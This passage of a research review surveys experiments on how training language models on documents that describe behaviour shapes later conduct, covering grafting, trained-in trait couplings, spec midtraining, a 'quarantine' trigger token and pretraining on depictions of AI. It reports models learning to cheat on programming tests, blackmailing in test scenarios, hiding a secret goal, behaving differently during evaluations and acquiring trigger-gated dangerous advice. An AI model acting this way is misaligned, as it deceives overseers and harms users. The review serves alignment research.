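The best evidence for a constant shift comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Gemma 3 12B on data that never stated the fact or trait to be learned. In one task the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and in others it learned distances from an unnamed city or the outputs of an unnamed function. It could then describe its attitude to risk, name the city or explain the function. When the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer, the vectors it added for a training example and for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar lay almost exactly along one line.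 Adding an average of these vectors to the original model reproduced some of the learning, and a vector trained from scratch did as well as the adapter or better. For the cities and functions, however, they added the trained vector only at the code name, so its effect was not constant across the text. In a task that made the model take risks only after a trigger, both methods taught the behavior but did not make the model report that it had a trigger. Above all, the training data consisted of choices and data points, not descriptions. One vector can supply the disposition behind every risky choice, but a model trained on a document about Pangolin has to connect a name to a habit that the document does not display.

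Other narrow training can also produce a vector with broad effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages activation differences, much as Minder and colleagues do, and uses the average to steer a model toward misbehavior outside the subject of its training. But Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary chats into the harmful-advice training data weakened the trace while leaving most of the misalignment. A vector may therefore be able to cause a behavior that doesn't depend on it alone.

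### Moving the learned change to another model

If the readable shift doesn't hold the described content, the content must be elsewhere in the change that training made to the weights. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied that change by moving it between two versions of a model, which they call *grafting*. They trained the pretrained version on documents, before it had any chat training, and added the resulting weight change $\Delta$ to the finished chat model:

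$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}).$$

The right-hand side shows why this might imitate mid-training. The weights contain the changes from both document training and chat training, although neither training process ran on weights changed by the other.

In their first test, Nutter and colleagues compared grafting with training the chat model directly. They used documents that describe a model's behavior, with four habits taken from *AuditBench*: concern for animal welfare, excessive optimism, cheating on programming tests and self-promotion. The documents also mention invented companies and products. The researchers measured how strongly each model showed the habits, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how strongly it treated the documents' invented entities as real. They also measured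 the gap between the probability each model gave to real things being real and the probability it gave to unrelated made-up things being real.

| Model and measure | No documents | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, belief in the documents' entities | 25.1% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, described habit | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, gap between real and made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
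| Llama 3.3 70B, belief in the documents' entities | 38.5% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, described habit | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gap between real and made-up | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |

Grafting fully preserved belief in the entities. It preserved belief in false claims about the world nearly as well. The grafted Qwen model scored 82 on five such claims, compared with 93 after direct training and 10 with no documents. Grafting preserved the described habits less reliably, producing about 80% of the increase from direct training in Qwen but only about a third in Llama.

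Here too, a model learned the content of the documents without fully acting on it. A later stage of training, meant to conceal the habits, cut Llama's average deficit from 32.1 points to 2.1. That stage included some conversations in which the model displayed the habit, which could have supplied what the graft lacked.

Direct training also had more side effects than grafting. Sutradhar and Roger had found that document-trained models become more likely to treat invented minerals as real, an effect Nutter and colleagues call *reality drift*. Qwen gave Harry Potter a 1% probability of being real before any documents, 25% after grafting, and 55% after direct training. The grafted model's belief in the documents' entities was just as strong, so most of the drift is not necessary for the belief. The readable trace on unrelated text might also be separable from the belief, and measuring it in a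 grafted model would be a good test.

### Where the documents leave their mark

Grafting works even though the pretrained model learned the documents' content without any chat training. That content must therefore rely mostly on representations that pretraining built and chat training left usable. Nutter and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is largely orthogonal to what chat training changes.

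"Orthogonal" here need not mean that the two weight changes are at right angles. If $C$ is the change from chat training and $f$ is some output of the model, such as its score for a false claim, then to second order

$$f(\theta+\Delta+C)-f(\theta) \approx \big[f(\theta+\Delta)-f(\theta)\big] + \big[f(\theta+C)-f(\theta)\big] + \Delta^{\top} H C,$$

where $\theta$ is the pretrained model and $H$ describes the curvature of $f$. The first two brackets are the effects of each change alone, and the last term is their interference. Successful grafting suggests that this interference is small for beliefs. For Llama's habits, it may be larger. Nothing in this result points to a particular layer or set of weights.

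Experiments on the OLMo-3 32B models, whose developers published checkpoints from each training stage, support this view. An adapter trained on documents before chat training worked on every later checkpoint of the Instruct version and hardly increased reality drift in the final Instruct model. Adapters trained at any later stage increased drift much more. This suggests that document training causes most of this drift when it starts from weights that chat training has already changed.

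Changes learned from demonstrations transferred less well. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen's pretrained version on chats containing bad medical advice, then added the resulting change to the chat model. The chat model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only 0.13% of the time, compared with 15.0% after direct training. The rate reached 15.8% only when they tripled the size of the change. They saw this mismatch only with chat-format data, while the changes learned from documents worked at normal strength. Training on documents and training on demonstrations may therefore depend on different parts of what a model has learned, although the experiments also differed in subject and in how they measured success.

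Later training can weaken the effects of training on documents. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that another group had mid-trained on documents about good conduct for an AI. Before chat training, the model never blackmailed anyone in a test scenario, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After the first stage of chat training, the rates rose to 31.5% and 37%, so most of the benefit was gone. But when Nutter and colleagues took the change produced by the documents and added it to the comparison model after that stage, its rate fell to 1.2%. The documents' effect can evidently coexist with chat training when the two changes are added together, yet mostly disappear when chat training comes afterward and can alter it.

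## Interventions that bring out a described behavior later

Chat training can hide what a model learned from documents, but other later training can bring out a described behavior that no earlier test had shown. If the dormant-association account is right, this should happen when the later training targets a habit that the documents link to that behavior, and rarely otherwise. Haiku showed more of the held-out biases after training on other biases from the same documents, but that experiment did not include later training on habits the documents didn't describe. Hahm and colleagues ran this control, using fictitious characters with two habits each.

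### Practicing one habit brings out another

The character Ducky explains science as a talking rubber duck might, and urges people to drop their human friends and keep only Ducky. Acaciawl is a character who loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum computing in order to conquer humanity. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,000 documents about each character in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed these with an equal amount of educational web text and trained all the weights of two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, on the mixture. Ducky's documents totaled about 480,000 words, far fewer than most of the document sets in earlier experiments.

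The researchers then used LoRA to train each model on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only one of the habits. For Ducky, these were science questions answered in the duck's voice. To test the other habit, they gave the model messages from people having trouble with a friend, and a judge model checked whether the replies told them to end the friendship.

Models trained only on the documents showed the practiced habit rarely or never, and they never showed the unpracticed one. Models given only the later training never showed the unpracticed habit either. Models given both showed it in 23% to 93% of replies across the three characters and two models. Hahm and colleagues call this kind of link, in which training a model on one behavior also brings out another, a *behavioral coupling*.

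To check whether any later training would have had this effect, they trained Qwen on similar habits that the documents do not describe:

| Character | Undescribed habit in later training | Rate of the character's unpracticed habit |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves cats | 0% |
| Acaciawl | Loves eagles | 9% |
| Quanquer | Is fascinated by artificial intelligence | 0% |
| Quanquer | Is fascinated by chemistry | 10% |
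| Ducky | Explains science like a classroom teacher | 0% |
| Ducky | Explains science like Mickey Mouse | 4% |

Training Qwen on the described habit gave 49% to 93%. The result therefore meets both conditions for a dormant association.

The Acaciawl control is weaker than it looks, because the instructions for writing the documents included the rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. A model that had learned this rule would avoid acacias after training on cats. Ducky's instructions contain no such rule, so the 0% and 4% are better evidence. The documents may also contain demonstrations as well as descriptions. An excerpt from a novel about Ducky, for example, probably shows Ducky talking someone out of a friendship, but the models did not copy this behavior until the later training.

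The coupling also depends on what else the later training teaches. When the researchers trained the model on the other habit instead, the love of acacias brought out the love of owls in 100% of replies, and the wish to conquer humanity brought out the interest in quantum computing in 97%. Training it to discourage friendships never brought out the duck's voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid that voice because the training replies were in ordinary prose, but they did not test this by rewriting the replies.

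### A chain across two sets of documents

In another experiment, the researchers added 1,000 documents about a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document described a character who both recommends whisky and speaks in the duck's voice, and the new documents did not use the name Ducky. After the researchers trained Qwen on the duck's voice alone, it recommended whisky 64% of the time.

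The other two chains also worked. The new documents linked Gumi, a Korean city, only to acacias, but after training on a love of owls, Qwen named Gumi as its favorite city in 100% of replies. After training on quantum computing, it asked for a Dyson sphere (a structure that collects a star's energy) around Polaris in 71% of replies. Without the documents, the same later training produced none of these responses.

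The researchers had turned off Qwen's written reasoning, so it could not write out the links before answering. It also could not have found the whisky through Ducky's name, because the whisky documents did not use that name. The shared habit of discouraging friendships must have provided some connection. The model may have followed that connection when it answered, or the later training may have already strengthened all three habits together.

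The experiment did not include a model trained on only the second set of documents. If that model also recommended whisky after training on the duck's voice, the chain would not explain the recommendation. The low rates in the control for undescribed habits make that result unlikely.

### Bringing out the habit without more training

Bringing out the described behavior did not require later training. Hahm and colleagues gave the document-trained Qwen a system prompt describing only one habit, such as a love of owls, and asked about the other. They also steered the model toward the first habit. The steering vector was the average activation on replies showing that habit minus the average on replies showing a contrasting one, such as a love of eagles.

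The vectors for owls and acacias might overlap, in which case steering toward owls would also steer directly toward acacias. The researchers therefore removed the overlap. If $v_{\text{owl}}$ and $v_{\text{acacia}}$ are the two vectors at one layer, the corrected vector is

$$\tilde v_{\text{owl}} = v_{\text{owl}} - \frac{\langle v_{\text{owl}}, v_{\text{acacia}}\rangle}{\lVert v_{\text{acacia}}\rVert^2}\, v_{\text{acacia}},$$

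which is at right angles to $v_{\text{acacia}}$. The table shows how often the other habit appeared:

| Character | Prompt describing one habit | Steering toward that habit | Steering with the overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | 56% | up to 60% | up to 70% |
| Quanquer | 47% | up to 90% | up to 80% |
| Ducky | 45% | up to 70% | up to 60% |

The steering rates are the highest found in a search over all 32 layers and several strengths. Each setting had only ten replies, so one reply changes a rate by 10 percentage points, and reporting the highest rate overstates how reliably steering works. But chance does not explain the effect, because prompting and uncorrected steering never brought out the other habit in a Qwen model that had not been trained on the documents.

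Neither a prompt nor steering changes the weights, so training on the documents alone must have stored the link there. Later training can strengthen or expose the link but isn't needed to create it. The results with the corrected vectors also rule out the simplest geometric explanation, that the steering vector for one habit works only because it contains part of the vector for the other.

These results do not rule out a shared representation of the character. The researchers extracted the vectors from the document-trained model, using prompts that made it love owls. If those prompts also led the model to represent Acaciawl, the owl vector would contain an Acaciawl component. Removing the acacia vector could leave that component, which later layers could use to produce the acacia answer. Adding the original Qwen's owl vector to the document-trained model would help test this.

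Several mechanisms could explain the results. The model may recall Acaciawl and look up its favorite tree, associate owls with acacias directly, or adopt Acaciawl's traits as its own, as the persona selection account would suggest. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. They prevented the effect by first training the model to make replies with the unpracticed habit less likely. The later training then produced the practiced habit in 98% to 100% of replies and the unpracticed one in none. The first training may have removed the link, or the model may have kept the link but stopped giving the answer it led to.

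### Why describing two things together might link them

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how training can link facts that merely occur together. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. But if it learns that Alice codes in Java, it may also infer, without good reason, that Raul does too.

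The researchers tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data included one fact about every invented person and a second fact about a fifth of them. The researchers then tested the models on the missing second facts, ranking the correct answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. When the cities and languages matched real ones, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. For arbitrary pairs, such as a country and a programming language, it was between 0.15 and 4.55.

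The models clearly learned some of these arbitrary links but not others. Five of the ten candidates were possible second facts, so a model that had learned only which kind of answer to give would average a rank of 2. Gemma-2-9B did much better than that for cities paired with the wrong languages, with an average rank of 0.19. Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55 on the same task, which is about what random ordering would give.

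The theory concerns a much smaller model with one layer, one attention head and no MLP:

$$f(X) = W_O W_V^\top X^\top X\, W_{KQ}\, x_T.$$

Here $X$ lists the tokens in the prompt, $x_T$ is the last of them, $W_{KQ}$ sets how much each token counts, and $W_O W_V^\top$ converts the tokens into scores for the possible answers. The researchers trained one version with $W_O$ and $W_V$ as separate matrices and another with a single matrix in place of their product. Both versions can represent the same functions and learned the training facts perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices could supply the missing facts.

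The difference arises because many solutions fit the data, and the form of the model affects which one gradient descent finds. With a single matrix, gradient descent is biased toward a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Each entry adds to that sum separately, and the entries that would connect Raul to particular languages stay uninformative because they aren't needed to fit the training examples. With separate matrices, gradient descent is biased toward a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). Reusing a few patterns keeps this norm small, so the solution with the smallest norm treats everyone who lives in Paris alike, including people whose language is never given in the data.

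Suppose that, for each city, $m_{\text{both}}$ people appear with both facts and $m_{\text{one}}$ with only the first. The score of the correct missing answer then exceeds that of any wrong answer by at least

$$\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{both}}}{m_{\text{one}}}},\; 1\right),$$

on a scale where the margin for training facts is at least 1. In the researchers' small experiment, one person in four had both facts, which gives $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$. For the single-matrix version, the margin over other possible second facts is zero. Nothing in the formula depends on whether living in a city causes someone to speak its language.

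Ducky's case has a similar structure. The documents give Ducky two habits, later training gives the assistant one of them, and the model extends the other to the assistant. But the theorem assumes a much simpler model than Qwen, with fixed attention, a single linear layer and a separate token for each person. A large model also has to recognize a style of reply as the habit that the documents described in words. Huang and colleagues leave deeper models to future work. The theorem also assumes that the model learns all the facts in one training run, while Hahm and colleagues trained in two stages.

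The order of training can affect whether a model transfers a property from one entity to another. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove that, in a stylized setting, a small model that first learns what two entities have in common gives them nearly parallel internal representations, so a further property it then learns for one transfers to the other. If the model learns the further property first, it still learns all the training facts but does not transfer the property.

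The training order for Ducky looks more like the one that should fail, because the model learns both of Ducky's habits before the assistant shares either. The theory's assumptions may explain the difference. The theory assumes that only the final layer changes during the second stage, so the representations of the two entities can no longer move closer together. Qwen's later training was not restricted in this way, and Qwen had presumably learned what a duck's voice was before it was trained on the text about Ducky. If resemblance is the mechanism, the later training should make the model's representation of the assistant more like its representation of Ducky. Hahm and colleagues did not measure this.

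### Documents meant to guide later training

Developers may want descriptions to bring out a behavior later. In *model spec midtraining*, which Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in May 2026, developers first train a model on documents describing the conduct they want, then on examples that cover only part of it. The documents are meant to determine how the model generalizes from the examples. In one experiment, as Jose and Stastny describe it, the documents linked certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and later training on those preferences also brought out the values.

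*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* independently repeated that experiment, with mixed results. The researchers trained six models on documents that linked liking cream cheese to either pro-American values or a concern for affordability, then trained versions with and without examples of liking cream cheese. They isolated the part of the effect that needs both the documents and the examples, using the same calculation that gave 22 points for Haiku's held-out biases. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five could not be distinguished from zero. After the documents about America, three of the models expressed more pro-American sentiment without the cheese examples than with them. The researchers see strong evidence that the documents shifted values directly, but only weak evidence that they did so by guiding the later training. At least part of the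 change therefore appeared without the cheese examples.

The same researchers found a larger benefit when they re-tested models that Li and colleagues had released. These models had trained on documents about good conduct and on examples of it with written reasoning. The scores show how often each model misbehaved in simulated tasks where it acted as an agent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
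|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Examples of good conduct | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Documents and examples | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 nearly all of the effect came from the examples. The comparison does not include models trained on the documents alone, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from guiding the later training.

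Conflicting examples weakened the effect. In the researchers' training runs on Qwen2.5, when 2% of the examples showed bad conduct, misbehavior rose from 0.06 to 0.31 in the model trained on the documents and from 0.44 to 0.65 in the model trained without them. At 20%, the document-trained model misbehaved as much as a model with only ordinary instruction training.

The main experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter with rules about skill and fair turns. The other described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. A planning model that was given neither rule chose the titles, audiences and topics for both sets, so the sets differed mainly in the rule. After document training and general chat training, the model was given 8,192 examples in which both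 rules led to the same choice.

The researchers then tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on cases where the rules conflicted. After training on the charter documents, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After training on the other documents, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favored the opposite rule cut these rates to 13% and 46%.

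This reversal is less surprising given that those 164 examples were the only ones that showed which rule to follow. The other 8,028 fit both rules. The documents had influenced which rule the model followed when the examples didn't settle it, and they lost most of that influence once the examples did. The model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so the change affected its behavior and not its ability to recall the charter.

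The charter documents included worked cases, which are demonstrations, as well as descriptions. The researchers gave each model examples covering five of the charter's seven clauses and tested it on the other two. The documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the worked cases for those clauses with descriptions of the same length, so part of the original gain came from the demonstrations.

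In another test, documents described an invented version of Python, and later training examples used four of its rules. As GLM trained on the examples, its use of those four rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of four other rules that appeared only in the documents fell from 75% to 50%. The models often solved problems by working around the undemonstrated rule.

This seems to contradict the couplings, but a described behavior may emerge more easily when later training does not teach an alternative to it. Science lessons in a duck's voice don't cover questions about friendship, so they don't teach another way to answer them. Training on programs written without a particular rule does teach the model another way to do the same job, much as the plain replies about friendship may have suppressed the duck's voice.

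The effect also depends on the training method. Training a Gemma 4 model on charter documents and then on ambiguous examples raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control. When the researchers replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, the difference was only 8 points. In a version that could write notes, the model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but chose the cheapest crew anyway.

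Documents can also limit what a model learns from later training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a special "quarantine" mode and wrote documents, mostly with sample conversations, about AIs that misbehave only in that mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on these documents, then trained it to give dangerous advice in response to prompts containing the token. On prompts without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same later training but not trained on the documents. Harmless habits in the same later training data, such as answering in German, still carried over to prompts without the token.

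The content of the documents explains only part of the effect. Some control documents said that the special mode made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or that it changed nothing. These lowered misbehavior on unrelated questions by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for the documents about unsafe conduct. The gap was wider on dangerous advice, where the control documents lowered misbehavior by 9 points and the documents about unsafe conduct by about 32. In reinforcement learning, the control documents did not reliably confine the misbehavior to the special mode. The method also did not work consistently in a smaller Nemotron model.

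Even without the token, telling the trained model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised its rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%. The same words had no such effect before the model was trained on dangerous advice.

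## Persona documents in pretraining and the assistant character

In the experiments so far, researchers added a small set of documents to a model already trained on most of the web. The web contains a lot of text about AI, from research papers to descriptions of films about murderous computers. If 1,000 documents about a fictional character can change a model's later behavior, this text may have helped form the assistant character.

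In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. Claude completed the sentence with making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The unfinished sentence makes a cliché likely, so the example is weak evidence about Claude's ordinary behavior, but the cliché almost certainly came from descriptions of AI in the pretraining text.

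### What the persona account predicts

On the persona selection account, the assistant is one of the many characters that a model learned to simulate in pretraining, and later training text acts as evidence about which one. For two candidate characters $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a training text $d$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid d)}{P(c_2 \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid c_1)}{P(d \mid c_2)} \cdot \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

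Training a model on chats in which the assistant inserts security holes into users' programs without being asked makes the assistant more malicious in general, because a malicious character is more likely to do this than a helpful one. A description can work the same way, since an article saying that the assistant answers in German is more likely to exist if the assistant does answer in German. Marks and colleagues interpret the Pangolin result this way. They also cite an experiment with documents saying that a model called Llama Nemotron adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to its Python code only during evaluations. After training on the documents, the model added type hints when it detected an evaluation.

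The formula also implies that a text should have no effect if it is equally likely whatever the assistant is like, because the first ratio on the right is then 1 and the odds stay the same. On a strict reading, articles about AI assistants should therefore change the assistant, but stories about unrelated people should not.

Evidence against the account would be an assistant that behaves in ways no human or fictional character would, or a model that represents its assistant with features unrelated to those it uses for characters in its pretraining text. Some assistants do behave very strangely. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its notes that this is correct, then began its answer by calling it incorrect. Marks and colleagues explain such cases as failed attempts to portray the character, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may give a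 chemist the wrong figure. This is plausible, but almost any odd behavior could be a failed portrayal, so behavior alone can hardly refute the account. A better test is to change what a model reads about AI and keep everything else the same.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. They trained one model on this ordinary mix and another on the mix without text about AI, a filter that removed about 9% of the web text. They trained two more on the ordinary mix plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The AI chooses well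 in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The documents are written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, film plots and other formats, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative. They are closer to descriptions than to demonstrations, because they mostly report an AI's decision from the outside and contain no chats in which the model itself decides.

To test the models, the researchers told each one that it was an AI and had it choose between a good and a bad action. They had based the documents on 2,671 of the test questions, writing about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on these questions. It includes two more models that were trained on the documents only in a short final stage, with a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the main runs.

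| Text about AI | Before chat training | After chat training | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI, final stage only | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, final stage only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

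The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, and most of it remained after chat training. The effect extended to 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks that had no matching documents, where the rate before chat training fell from 40% to 6%. A model could do this well by learning one rule, such as choosing whatever keeps humans in control, so the result doesn't show that it acquired a generally better character.

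Documents about badly behaved AI, spread throughout pretraining, raised the rate only slightly, and not at all on the textbook questions. After chat training, the model trained on these documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to remove. But the improvement began before chat training, in the second part of pretraining, even though the share of documents about badly behaved AI had not changed, and they have no clear explanation for this. Because of the cost, they also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

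Marks and colleagues cite this study as evidence that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign. That is true of the documents in the final stage but not of those spread throughout pretraining. The persona account does not easily explain why more evidence of bad character should leave the assistant better behaved.

If documents change which character the assistant is, related traits should change too. Before chat training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored lower on tests of manipulativeness and psychopathy, but scores for the Big Five personality traits hardly differed between models. Chat training then removed most of the differences. Tice and colleagues conclude that their documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality.

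Two kinds of fiction had far less effect than the scenario documents on how the model acted as an AI. The researchers rewrote public-domain books to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast companion. They also wrote stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. The scenario documents had the advantage of closely matching the test, and they contained little plot. When told that it was the invented entity, the model chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, which suggests that the stories had shaped that character. However, the researchers had also filtered text about AI out of this model's training data, which by itself makes the bad action less common.

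### Giving the assistant a voice during pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserted first-person reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Another model wrote them, based on a constitution, which is a written set of values. Each reflection comments on the text before it and may cite articles of the constitution. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless, so that the persona would not appear only beside harmful material.

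These reflections are demonstrations, because they contain the speech that the researchers want from the assistant. The study is therefore indirect evidence about descriptions, except for one comparison. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers rewrote the reflections in the third person, and the resulting model followed the constitution barely better than one trained without reflections. At that scale, at least, training on descriptions of the values had much less effect than training on text that expressed them.

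The main models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. To test whether timing matters, the researchers gave one model the reflections throughout pretraining and another the same reflections only near the end. Two control models were trained without the reflections, and for one of them the researchers also filtered out harmful documents. All the models were then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, whose replies express the same persona.

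The models trained on the reflections from the start followed the constitution best. They also chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that the results of a life-saving drug trial are fabricated, and must decide whether to report this or hide it to keep the drug available. The model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late reflections. The difference was only about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The models with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while all the others put learning and creativity first.

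Late reflections made the model resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its refusals) but barely affected its choices in the dilemmas. This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' result, where documents added in a short final stage were about as effective as documents added throughout. Many of the test questions matched Tice and colleagues' documents, but none of the dilemmas matched the reflections. Text that closely resembles a test may work at any point in training, while a broader change of values may need longer. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the conflict.

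The researchers also tested whether the assistant takes its values from the persona in the pretraining text. They removed from the chat training every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then checked whether the assistant still cited that article. They repeated this for five articles. The model with early reflections cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, and did so for four of the five articles. The model without reflections never did. This resembles Haiku's use of biases that its later training had left out, and it is good evidence that chat training connected the assistant to something the model had learned earlier.

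The connection depends on the style of the chat training. When the researchers kept the same prompts but used the original replies, which do not express the persona, the early reflections no longer gave the model an extra advantage in the dilemmas. Using the pretraining marker in the chat format made little difference. So the assistant's replies had to sound like the persona, and a shared label was not enough. The account of Brad Pitt with amnesia would suggest the opposite, because what is missing in that account is a name.

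### Traits that pass from human characters

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests a strict reading of the persona account by using training text that, on that reading, should contain no evidence about the assistant. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6 on short stories with only human characters. In one experiment, a character gives good advice until the person asking insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. Only 100 of the 6,000 stories included this behavior. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with rude users.

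Those stories show the behavior in dialogue, so the model could have imitated it. Another experiment comes closer to a pure description. The characters in its stories give equally helpful advice about spreadsheets and about grief, but the narration suggests which they enjoy. One woman's fingers settle on the keys like a pianist's, while another character's stop in mid-keystroke. No character states a preference or chooses between tasks. The researchers then had Kimi choose:

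| Stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference suggested | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The model inferred an attitude from body language and applied it to its own choices, including choices between kinds of task that the stories never mentioned. The persona account explains the spread to unmentioned tasks well, because people who like spreadsheets tend to like logic puzzles.

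The researchers then tested whether the assistant picks up more habits from characters who resemble it. They wrote 4,000 stories about a helpful character and 4,000 about a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful character starts talking about bees and the dismissive one starts talking about crows. In a second dataset they swapped the two topics, in case one habit was easier to learn. After training, Kimi showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations that contained the trigger and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When both characters were polite and one of them asked for help instead of giving it, the gap was smaller, at about 30% to 20%.

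A system prompt that made Kimi dismissive reversed the result, and Kimi showed the dismissive character's habit more often. Kimi had therefore learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which was more frequent. This is strong evidence that resemblance matters. It also rules out simple word-matching, because the word "don't" came before both habits.

Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a test that changed only one detail. They wrote stories in which a university's name appears on a sweatshirt or a coffee cup, and varied whether the university was elite, such as Yale, or less prestigious, such as Wichita State. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other characters' habit in 21.7%. The researchers infer that the model represents its assistant as more like people from elite universities.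 The model could instead be deferring to prestige. The researchers doubt this because Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility hardly affected whether a model believed an implanted claim, but the documents in that study did not set two sources against each other.

### Habits that fit no character

The persona account has trouble explaining the bee and crow examples. Security holes may suggest malice because the two appear together in ordinary text, but ordinary text doesn't link being helpful with talking about bees when told not to do something. The stories also contain no evidence that the assistant is one of their characters. On the strict reading, the odds in the formula should not have changed.

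*Story Imprinting* proposes a simpler description of what happened. Let $L_T(x)$ be the model's internal state just after a trigger $T$ appears in a text $x$, and let $B$ be the behavior that follows. Training on the stories teaches

$$L_T(\text{story}) \to B,$$

and the model then produces $B$ in a chat to the extent that $L_T(\text{chat})$ is similar to $L_T(\text{story})$. A polite adviser in a story and an assistant in a chat put the model in similar states, so the adviser's habit carries over. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans, so for this purpose being helpful seems to matter more than being an AI.

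A looser version of the persona account could fit these results. The stories may teach the model something about helpful characters in general, and the assistant is a helpful character. The text would then change the whole population of characters as well as the choice among them. This version is more believable but harder to test, because it no longer predicts that stories about strangers won't affect the assistant. It is also hard to distinguish from a link between traits that occur together, like the one through which practicing one of Ducky's habits brought out the other.

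For descriptions, the practical difference is whether the model has to work out that a text is about the assistant. The story results suggest that a model can sometimes pick up a habit merely because its assistant resembles the person who has it. But most of the models learned the stories as chat replies, in which the user asks for a story and the assistant writes it, and this could have tied the characters to the assistant. The researchers got broadly similar results when they trained a pretrained DeepSeek model on the stories as plain documents, though the effect was much weaker when they mixed in text like that used for pretraining. Mixing in other text may also help explain why fiction had so little effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

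### Looking for the assistant inside the model

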